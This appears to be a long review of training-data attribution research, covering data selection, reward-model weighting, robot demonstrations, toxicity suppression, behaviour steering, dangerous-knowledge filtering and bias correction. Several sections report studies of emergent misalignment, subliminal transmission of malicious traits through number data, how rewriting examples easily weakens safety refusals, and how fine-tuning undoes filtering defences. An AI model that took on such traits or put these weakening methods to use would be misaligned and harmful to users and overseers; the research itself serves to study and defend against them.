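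The target set came from spare examples of most of the same 38 tests. This is legitimate because the test questions stayed separate, but it gives metagradients a big advantage over a general filter. The result shows that metagradients make very good use of target examples. It is weaker evidence for how well they would work for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

#### Instruction tuning

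In the second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on data chosen from 270,679 instructions and answers. The two targets were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

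These gains are small. With 920 test questions, each BBH accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points from question sampling alone, so the improvement there could be luck. MMLU had 18,721 questions, and its 1.3-point gain over training on all the data is more believable. The target sets contained only 23 examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU, and the gap between the loss on those examples and on separate validation examples widened over the rounds. Engstrom and colleagues used the validation examples to decide when to stop.

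An attack on training data gives stronger evidence that metagradients reflect how training works. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter a small fraction of a CIFAR-10 model's training images, which cut its accuracy on unseen photographs from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had only cut it to 91%.

### Learning a rule that weights new data

A list of counts is useless for data that arrives next month. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, extended metagradient descent to cover new data and larger models. They worked on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. A reward model r learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other, with the loss

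−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.693.

They made three main changes:

- The weights can take any value from zero upwards, so no example has to be all in or all out.
- They divide the training run into segments, typically 5–10% of its length, and update the weights after each one.
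- Instead of storing a weight for every example, they can learn a rule that computes the weight from a numerical summary of the text. The rule has 4,609 parameters however large the pool is.

The segments reduce computation, but they can't be too short. Looking only one training step ahead worked significantly worse, which Driss and colleagues suggest may explain some earlier failures of reweighting. Deng and colleagues found that long horizons also cause problems, because errors in approximate influence estimates build up.

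#### Weights against selection

The main comparison trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The target was 6,796 preferences about science, mathematics and coding, with another 6,796 held out for testing. The learned weights reached a test loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than training on the same data unweighted. The rival methods each scored the pool and kept the best-scoring share:

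| Selection method | Test loss keeping 10% | Test loss keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 |

Keeping only the top tenth produced models that did far worse than random guessing. People had preferred the shorter answer in 81% of the pairs that TracIn ranked highest, compared with 40% of the whole pool. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour short answers, but Driss and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the high losses.

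Weighting also uses thousands of target examples that ordinary training on the pool doesn't use, so a developer might do better by training on them directly. Driss and colleagues tested this on a smaller pool and found that, however many target examples they had, it was best to reserve 250 for setting the weights and train on the rest.

#### Mixed sources and larger models

In another experiment, Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, label pairs of answers, and it agreed with people 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human ones gave a worse model than the human labels alone when there were no weights on the examples, but the best model of all when there were. When they mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators, the weights on those examples fell and the model nearly always recovered.

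Weights learned with the half-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a rule learned on about 50,000 pairs still helped when applied to the full human data set. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that rankings of text blocks barely carried over between pretraining runs. But such a simple rule can use only broad properties of an example, and those may carry over even when the ranking of individual examples doesn't. The reward models also all came from one family and went through the same kind of fine-tuning, which may have helped the weights carry over.

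Because the search is nested, the developer can choose data for a goal that differs from the training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted reward models that rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's users do. Ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.54, and training directly on a smooth version of the ranking measure gave 0.33. Keeping the ordinary training loss and using the ranking measure to choose the data weights gave 0.63.

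The method still overfits. With the largest pool and a target set of 3,000 expert questions, the first few updates lowered the test loss and later ones raised it.

### Choosing demonstrations and generating examples

Collecting each training example for a robot can require a person to demonstrate the task by guiding the robot through it, so there is especially good reason to remove or avoid useless examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, scored demonstrations by their estimated influence on whether the robot succeeded. They combined each demonstration's rank for its own task with its rank for all the other tasks, to stop a few tasks from dominating the selection. In a simulation with 50 tasks, a robot model fine-tuned on half of 2,500 demonstrations succeeded 30.3% of the time on average, compared with 29.4% when fine-tuned on all of them. Removing demonstrations at random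 also sometimes improved performance.

On six tasks with real robots, Xu and colleagues compared four ways of training one model for all the tasks:

| Demonstrations used | Success over 150 trials |
|---|---|
| All 720 | 60.0% |
| Two-thirds, chosen by influence | 68.0% |
| Two-thirds, chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two-thirds, chosen by expert ratings of quality | 47.3% |

The lead over using all the demonstrations is 12 more successes in 150 trials, which could be chance. The lead over random choice is much less likely to be chance. Selecting by expert ratings gave poor results, so the demonstrations people admire may not be the best ones to learn from.

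In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use attribution to decide which robot demonstrations to collect. A model that reads images and text proposes tasks, people record a few demonstrations of each, and MAGIC estimates how each demonstration affects the loss on a small set of demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. People then record more demonstrations of the task with the best average score. The method recomputes the scores as the data grow, because further demonstrations of a task help less once the data cover it well. Dass and colleagues report better results than experienced roboticists achieved when they used their own judgement to choose what to collect.

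Fan and colleagues use the LESS score to generate training data. One model writes instructions for turning a document into a question and answer, and a second model follows them. The first model is trained by reinforcement learning, with the LESS score of the resulting pair as its reward. On history questions, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the generated data reached 57.0%, compared with 52.8% for training on the best of nine published data sets. Those data sets differ in size, sources and authorship, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the influence score contributed. For the medical version, the target set came from the test split of MedQA, which was also one of the evaluation benchmarks, so the MedQA result is weak evidence of the method's performance.

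### When the filtered text runs out

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments with models of up to 7–9 billion parameters in which models trained on unfiltered web text began to outperform those trained on filtered text once the filtered text had been repeated too many times.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a pool holds 100 units of text and a filter keeps the best 20. Each unit it keeps is worth 2 the first time the model trains on it, and half as much on each further pass. An average unit in the full pool is worth 1.

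| Units of training | Value from the filtered text | Value from the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 100 | 77.5 | 100 |

The filter selects better text in every row, but by the last row the model has trained on that text five times. The best filter therefore depends on the training budget, and a filter chosen in a small experiment that never repeats data will be too strict for the final run. Learned weights reduce this problem because they can give mediocre text less weight without removing it.

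### Charging attribution for its own computing

Computing an example's gradient takes about as much computation as a training step on it. If a developer wants to train on 10 billion tokens chosen from 100 billion, scoring the whole pool with the model itself takes about as much computation as ten training runs. A scoring model a tenth of the size reduces this to about one run. Scoring and training together then take about twice the computation of training alone, so a fair baseline would use twice the training computation on data chosen at random or filtered with little computation. Few published comparisons include this baseline.

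The DATE-LM benchmark came close for language-model data, and a simple classifier beat gradient similarity on it. Driss and colleagues do count the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) used by their method and its rivals. On one pool, their weights gave a better result for the same computing from 58 GPU-hours onwards. The rivals' totals leave out the search for the best share to keep and the training of the models used for scoring. They therefore understate the computing the rivals needed, so the advantage is probably real. However, all the rivals in that comparison are attribution methods too, and a simple classifier might have given a better result for the same computing than any of them.

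The computation needed is also falling quickly. Xu and colleagues cut the influence calculation for their robot model from 8,055 GPU-hours to 26, partly by compressing each layer's inputs and error signals before combining them into a gradient. A rule learned once on a small model can also be reused in many later runs, which spreads the computation used to learn it across all of them.

Matlin and colleagues see explanation as attribution's distinctive value, and they propose a test of whether its explanations justify the computation. Researchers would derive a rule from attribution on 10 billion tokens, use it to select training data from a separate 20 billion tokens, and compare the results with those of perplexity filters, classifiers and mixture methods. The budget for attribution would include indexing, scoring, trial runs and a capped amount of human reading. For the other methods, researchers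 could use the same total budget for more training data or more trials. If the rule failed, retraining small models could help show whether the explanation was wrong or the scores were inaccurate.

A developer can also skip attribution, train small models on several candidate data sets, and keep the data set that produces the best model. This measures the desired outcome directly, so it avoids attribution error. Matlin and colleagues accept that such trials, or filters that need little compute, may be enough for many decisions. But a trial can only compare candidates that somebody thought of, and studies with models of up to 7 billion parameters found that classifier scores and rankings from small models can diverge from more direct measures of the text's usefulness. The case for attribution is strongest when a broad category contains documents with opposite effects, or when two plausible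 explanations would lead to different filters.

Nobody has yet run the proposed test. Until someone does, a developer pretraining a general model has good reason to start with low-compute filters and direct trials. The evidence for attribution is stronger in fine-tuning, where the data pool is small enough to score and a target set can define the task.

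## Changing training data to steer specific behaviours

A developer may want a model to insult people less often, or admit more readily that it doesn't know something, without changing in other ways. In several experiments, penalising or rewriting the training examples responsible for a behaviour changed it more than deleting them did. Deleting the examples and retraining, though the obvious approach, had surprisingly little effect.

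### Deleting toxic documents and suppressing toxic tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, first tried to reduce toxicity by deleting training documents. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, then used influence functions to rank the documents by how much each raised the probability of a set of toxic completions. They deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21% and reduced accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage by 13%.

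Part of the problem was the ranking. Text that helps a model write English also helps it write toxic English, so documents full of harmless words can score highly. A long document may also contain only one toxic sentence. The IF-Guide method changes the scores in three ways:

- It computes each score for toxic completions and again for harmless ones, then subtracts. A comma that raises both by 5 gets 0, while an insult that raises them by 3 and 0 keeps its 3.
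- It scores each token separately. This is possible because a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its gradient splits up in the same way.
- It considers only tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents where they are most concentrated. It also takes the token on either side of each one, and stops when it has flagged 2% of the training data.

Training then penalises the model for predicting the flagged tokens. If p is the probability that the model gives to each token, the loss on a document is

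−Σ log p (ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p (flagged tokens).

With λ = 1, the penalty effectively gives each flagged token a data weight of −1, whereas deletion would give it 0. The difference matters because no method flags every token it should. Suppose an insult appears ten times and the method flags six of those occurrences. Deletion leaves four examples that train the model to use the insult, whereas the penalty also uses the six flagged examples to train the model against it.

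Negative weights are also risky, because the loss can keep falling without limit as a flagged token becomes less likely. When Coalson and colleagues raised λ above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

To measure toxicity, they sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt and scored each continuation from 0 to 1 with the Detoxify classifier. For a model with a billion parameters, the table gives the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

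| Method, Pythia-1B | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing documents that Detoxify flags | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human preferences | 0.437 | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Steering word choice with a second model | 0.162 | 13.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

Across the four models trained from scratch, IF-Guide cut the first measure by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 and the second by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. The choice of tokens and the penalty both contributed. In a model with 410 million parameters, 57.5% of prompts led to a toxic continuation after ordinary training. Ignoring the flagged tokens lowered this to 26%, and penalising them lowered it to 9%.

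The largest of these factors probably overstate the method's effect, because the same classifier, Detoxify, chose the toxic queries and graded the results. When Coalson and colleagues graded Pythia-1B with a different classifier, designed for subtler toxicity, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by a factor of 2.4. That is still a big improvement, and better than any of the alternatives they tested.

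Fluency also suffered more in the larger model. Perplexity rose from 25.8 to 26.8 in Pythia-160M but from 17.8 to 23.0 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the larger models had too little training data and expect the problem to shrink in real deployments, but they could not test this. Applying the penalty while further training a finished model looks like the better option for now. It cut the two measures by factors of 3.0 to 4.9 and 3.9 to 8.3, while raising perplexity by at most 0.5%.

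They also argue that their models never learn toxic concepts, but one of their experiments makes this doubtful. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones, and pushed the activity backwards along it. Both toxicity measures rose to 1.0, which suggests that the model had learned what toxic text is and how to avoid it. One would expect this from a penalty, since the model has to recognise the flagged tokens to make them unlikely.

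### Attributing a trait instead of a reply

For toxicity, researchers had thousands of ready-made examples to use as queries. Traits such as malice or flattery are harder to pin down with particular replies. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore measure the trait inside the model. The starting point is a direction v in the activity of one layer that is associated with the trait. If a(x) is the layer's activity on a test text x, the measurement is

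φ(θ) = v · a(x),

which is large when the trait's direction is strongly active. The rest of the influence calculation stays the same.

This helps because the probability of a reply depends on all its words, including those unrelated to the trait. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to clusters of training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. With the "evil" direction as the measurement, the top clusters were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Training text that only helps the model write about the law has little effect on the new measurement.

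The wording of the query still has some effect, because the activity has to be measured on some text. The results also depend on whether v represents the trait.

#### Tests on emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment. It is a hard test for attribution methods because the training examples may share no words or topic with the behaviour they cause.

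Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four data sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples by influence on the "evil" trait, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the models, and had another language model rate the answers. They did the same for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

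Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions in every setting. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them. With insecure code, a model trained on the full mixture scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, while one trained on a subset chosen by influence scored about ten times higher. A few examples can therefore have a strong effect that the rest of the data normally dilutes. The same rankings could also help someone make a model more harmful.

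#### A faster filter and where it fails

Concept Influence takes as long as ordinary influence functions, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to estimate curvature. Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut called Vector Filter, which runs the model on each training example z and computes v · a(z). It needs no gradients and took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster.

Vector Filter was tested on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score, on a scale of 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also gave 67 for instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. The filtered set therefore achieved the same instruction score with far less data, but its evil score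 was only 1.5 points lower.

Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data were unlike the test questions. With mathematical mistakes, for instance, it could not identify the examples that made the model malicious. A wrong sum isn't overtly malicious, so it barely activates the "evil" direction, even if training on it changes how the model answers other questions. Concept Influence was more reliable because its gradients estimate the effect of training on the example. A third method, Projection Difference, subtracts the model's activity on its own answer from its activity on the training answer. It was slower than Vector Filter but eight times faster than Concept Influence. It worked in some cases where Vector Filter failed, but it also became unreliable when the training data were very different from the test questions.

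### Behaviours that survive filtering

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported much less success with ordinary fine-tuning data in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first checked their methods on a planted case of emergent misalignment, where the training data mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

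| Selection method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in internal activity during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on internal activity) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Influence functions barely beat random removal, though they did better in Kowal and colleagues' experiments. The method based on shifts in activity removed fewer financial examples than EK-FAC but lowered misalignment much more, so it seems to have found the more harmful ones. Having a language model read the data worked best, but bad financial advice is easy to recognise, and this method might do worse on examples whose effects are less obvious.

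Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 varied examples. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. This generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did, except in the case of refusing harmful requests.

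Removing 10% of the data did not make the model produce "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings".

Their preferred explanation is that the model could already behave like an assistant before this fine-tuning, because its earlier training included assistant-style conversations. Fine-tuning on almost any helpful answers would then bring out all the habits together. In support of this, training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours but did not increase refusal. Adding the examples that the best methods had linked to refusal brought refusal back.

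That would explain why filtering works well on planted data and badly on general habits. If a behaviour comes from an earlier stage of training, removing fine-tuning examples cannot remove its source. But Rosser and Lee used only about 1% of the available fine-tuning data and trained a small set of added parameters, so a full-scale run might give different results. They also couldn't rule out that these habits come from weak effects spread over thousands of fine-tuning examples.

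### Rewriting the responses

Deleting a training example may be a weak way to change a behaviour, even when the example affects that behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different changes to the same influential examples. They mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that nobody can answer reliably. They measured it as the average log-probability of suitable abstentions to 300 questions, and ranked the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters by its influence on this measure.

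They took 2.5% of the data from the top of the ranking, where the scores predicted that more weight would increase abstention, and 2.5% from the bottom, where they predicted the opposite. They then retrained after one of four changes:

- deleting the chosen examples;
- doubling their weight;
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers with abstentions;
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers with ones that encourage the model to answer.

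One example near the bottom included a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know". The original answer compared them confidently. The third change would replace that answer with a statement that the model has no reliable answer.

Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Trying other weights revealed no steady relationship between weight and effect. Rewriting examples as abstentions raised the abstention rate, and rewriting them with the opposite answers lowered it. These effects were larger and more persistent than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

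#### What the scores had found

Deletion and doubling failed, which is evidence that the scores do not reliably predict the effects of reweighting. But the scores can find questions where a new answer would have a large effect, as the success of rewriting shows.

An example's gradient depends on its answer as well as its question. If the model would have given a similar answer anyway, doubling or deleting the example changes little. Rewriting the answer changes the gradient, and often makes it larger because the model gives the new answer a low probability. Some of the effect of rewriting therefore doesn't depend on influence scores, which is why the comparison with random examples matters. To check how rewriting changed the gradients, Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with abstentions as the answers. The scores rose, and those of the examples from the bottom of the ranking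 changed from negative to positive.

Examples from both ends of the ranking were good targets for rewriting. The size of a score seems more informative than its sign, as in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

Luo and colleagues also selected examples with a probe that detects unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting examples selected with influence scores. Rewriting them to encourage abstention was much less effective, probably because many of the original answers were already abstentions. These results favour using influence scores to strengthen a behaviour, though the probe may be enough to weaken one.

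Abstention increased mostly on the kinds of question used in the measurement, such as those with a false premise. It increased less on questions that were subjective or lacked context, so the models hadn't simply learned to decline everything.

#### Refusing harmful requests

The experiment was repeated on safety refusals with one 7-billion-parameter model. Higher scores in the table are better. XSTest is meant to reveal models that refuse harmless requests because the requests sound dangerous. The influential examples here are the highest-ranked ones.

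| Change to 2.5% of the data | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Influential examples rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Influential examples rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
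| Influential examples doubled | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Influential examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |

Again, rewriting examples had much larger effects than doubling or deleting them. Choosing examples by influence mattered less consistently, since randomly chosen examples weakened refusal almost as much on WildJailbreak. Weakening safety was also far easier than strengthening it.

Turning influential training examples into refusals halved the model's XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing too much, but the score fell by exactly the same amount when they rewrote the examples to discourage refusal, so excessive refusal can't fully explain the changes. A developer would need to fix the drop in score before using the method for safety.

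Editing training data does not always change a model's behaviour. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training examples and found no reduction in how often the model used bold. This was a quick test, and the result could depend on which examples they edited, but the result is consistent with their view that the model had learned the habit earlier.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

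A refusal learned in fine-tuning offers little protection once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can fine-tune the model again to remove it. Removing text about the refused topic before pretraining could give more durable protection, because the model never learns the information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on text related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They searched for blocked terms rather than using influence scores, and flagged any document that contained at least two. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

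The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for the final stage. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, which supports the claim that filtering need not damage unrelated abilities. The results are weaker evidence that the model keeps harmless biology knowledge, because a filter this broad must also remove useful text on that subject.

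They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but less sensitive biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options together, and the filtered models scored about the same as chance on that test.

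To test whether the ignorance would last, they fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning at least ten times longer than models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the other models' protection but had no effect on the filtered ones.

Resistance here means only that a model still scores below the unfiltered baseline after the fine-tuning, which is how the project's summary page, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, defines success. All the models' scores rose. The researchers don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little of it.

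A filtered model can also use information it finds elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on chosen topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer in the prompt. Filtering will therefore offer less protection as models gain search tools, although a person with the same tools could find the information directly.

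O'Brien and colleagues expected that also teaching the models false information about the topic would work better than filtering alone. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models still learned the subject's vocabulary from the papers, which helped them guess. Rewriting answers as abstentions is easier, because one simple response can serve for many questions, whereas false facts must form a coherent alternative before a model will learn them.

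#### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document can contain a few dangerous sentences among many useful ones. The same problem arises with toxicity, as in IF-Guide. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged other abilities less than filtering whole documents.

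They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. This is encouraging for developers of larger models, but filtering still weakened other abilities somewhat. Medicine is also a large, distinctive subject, and a narrow set of dangerous facts might be harder to separate from ordinary science.

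### Traits that no reader can see

All these filters depend on a recognisable connection between an example and what it teaches, but a model can also pick up a trait from examples with no such connection. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. When the trait was a fondness for owls, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

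The same happened with misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Neither people nor language models could find the trait by reading the data. The trait generally did not pass between models with different starting points, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message that every model could read.

#### How numbers can teach a preference

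A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. It maps an input (a, b) to the output θ₁a + θ₂b, and both parameters start at 0. Suppose the trait is the output on the input (1, 0), and earlier training has moved a "teacher" copy to θ = (1, 0). The teacher's trait score is then 1, and the untrained student's is 0.

Now the student trains on an unrelated input, (0.6, 0.8), for which the teacher outputs 0.6. One gradient step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.5, moves the student to (0.18, 0.24). This raises its trait score to 0.18, although it was not trained on the trait question.

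For any input (a, b), the teacher's answer is a, and the student's first step raises its trait score by 0.5a². This is never negative, so the effects of different inputs add up instead of cancelling. A student with different internal wiring might represent the same input as (−0.6, 0.8), and its trait score would fall by 0.18. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if teacher and student share a starting point, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student further from the teacher.

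#### Whether attribution could detect it

Comparing gradients could detect the effect in the toy model. The gradient product for the example above is 0.36, which correctly predicts that giving that example more weight would raise the trait. Influence scores have one advantage over every filter based on reading, because they don't depend on whether a person can see a connection between the numbers and owls.

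In a real model, however, the trait could come from thousands of examples that each have a tiny effect. No example would stand out in a ranking, and deleting the top 10% would leave most of the effect. The developer might learn more by comparing the average score of the whole data set with that of similar data from a model without the trait. If the data set's average was clearly higher, the developer could discard the entire set.

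Even that would require the developer to suspect the trait in advance, because the calculation starts from a measurement of it. Cloud and colleagues tested whether the trait could be detected by reading the data, but did not test influence scores. Rosser and Lee's results are a reason for caution, since EK-FAC struggled to find even openly bad financial advice. Until someone shows that attribution works on such data, it is safer to record which model generated each training example, and to avoid training a new model on the outputs of one with an unwanted trait when the two models share a starting point.

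## Bias correction by removing or reweighting examples

A classifier can be right most of the time and still perform badly on one group of people. Deleting influential training examples has worked much better for this problem than for reducing toxicity or changing the general behaviour of language models, where it had little effect.

*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) found that researchers who study training data use "bias" to refer to skewed class sizes, subjective labelling and inconsistent annotation. Some of the methods below are meant to raise accuracy for a neglected group, others are meant to equalise decisions between groups, and one mainly corrects wrong labels. A method that succeeds at one of these tasks won't necessarily succeed at the others.

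### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose a classifier predicts from a photograph whether a person is young or old. Of its 50,000 training photographs, 40,000 show old men or young women, and only 10,000 show old women or young men. This correlation between gender and age is spurious, meaning that it exists in the training data but doesn't hold in general. A classifier that used only gender would be 80% accurate on photographs with the same mixture, but 0% accurate on old women and young men.

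Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure. Researchers calculate the accuracy for each group separately and report the lowest.

### How D3M chooses examples to delete

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, set up this age problem using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Their method needs group labels for a validation set but not for the much larger training set. It works as follows:

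1. For each validation example, fit a linear datamodel of the log-odds of the correct answer. TRAK estimates the coefficients from 100 models, each trained on half the data.
2. Average the coefficients within each group. The result, τ(g)ᵢ, estimates how training example i affects group g.
3. Train a model on all the data and measure its average loss ℓ_g on each group.
4. Give each training example the score

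   Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(βℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(βℓ_g), with β = 1.

5. Delete every example with a negative score and retrain.

The score is a weighted average of an example's effects on the groups, with more weight on groups where the model does badly. For example, if there are two groups, old men with a loss of 0.2 and old women with a loss of 1.2, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If a training photograph raises the log-odds by 0.04 for old men and lowers them by 0.02 for old women, its score is about −0.004, so the method deletes it. With β = 0, the groups would count equally and the photograph would stay. With a very large β, only the worst group would count, which could be a mistake if the model does badly on several groups.

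### What deletion achieved

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on the age task and three others. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to predict whether a person is blond, and 94% of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, it is to classify a bird as a land or water species, and most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. In MultiNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "not" are a misleading clue. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

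| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data (DFR) | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Batches balanced by group | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
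| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

GroupDRO changes the training objective instead of the data, by minimising the loss of the worst-performing group. It needs a group label for every training example. D3M did about as well without these labels, except on Waterbirds, where it did much better. That gap may be due mainly to GroupDRO's settings in this experiment, since simply balancing the batches with the same labels reached 81.2%.

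Balancing CelebA-Age by deletion would mean removing 30,000 of the 40,000 majority examples. Jain and colleagues say in their introduction that D3M removed 2.4 times fewer examples than balancing, or about 12,500, but in their results they say that removing 10,000 was enough. The figures may differ because D3M's rule of deleting every example with a negative score removes slightly more than the best number. Even the lower figure is at least a fifth of the data, which is more than the "small number of examples" in their abstract suggests.

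Many of the deleted photographs came from recognisable groups, such as young people with grey hair or old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of those were mislabelled. A platinum-blond person, for instance, might be labelled "gray hair". Jain and colleagues also deleted five such groups completely, including the examples with positive scores, and worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%. This gain is smaller than D3M's, but deleting whole groups gives developers a rule that people can read and question.

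#### The cost to other groups

Worst-group accuracy can rise while accuracy on other groups falls. Jain and colleagues also report the average accuracy across groups, which rose with D3M on all four tasks. But on CelebA-Age the average rose only from 78.0% to 81.1%, while the worst group gained almost 19 points. These figures imply that average accuracy on the three groups that initially did better must have fallen from 85.1% to at most 82.9%. On CelebA-Blond, the same calculation gives a fall from 94.8% to at most 91.4%. These losses are much smaller than the gains, and many people would accept them, but a developer should report them.

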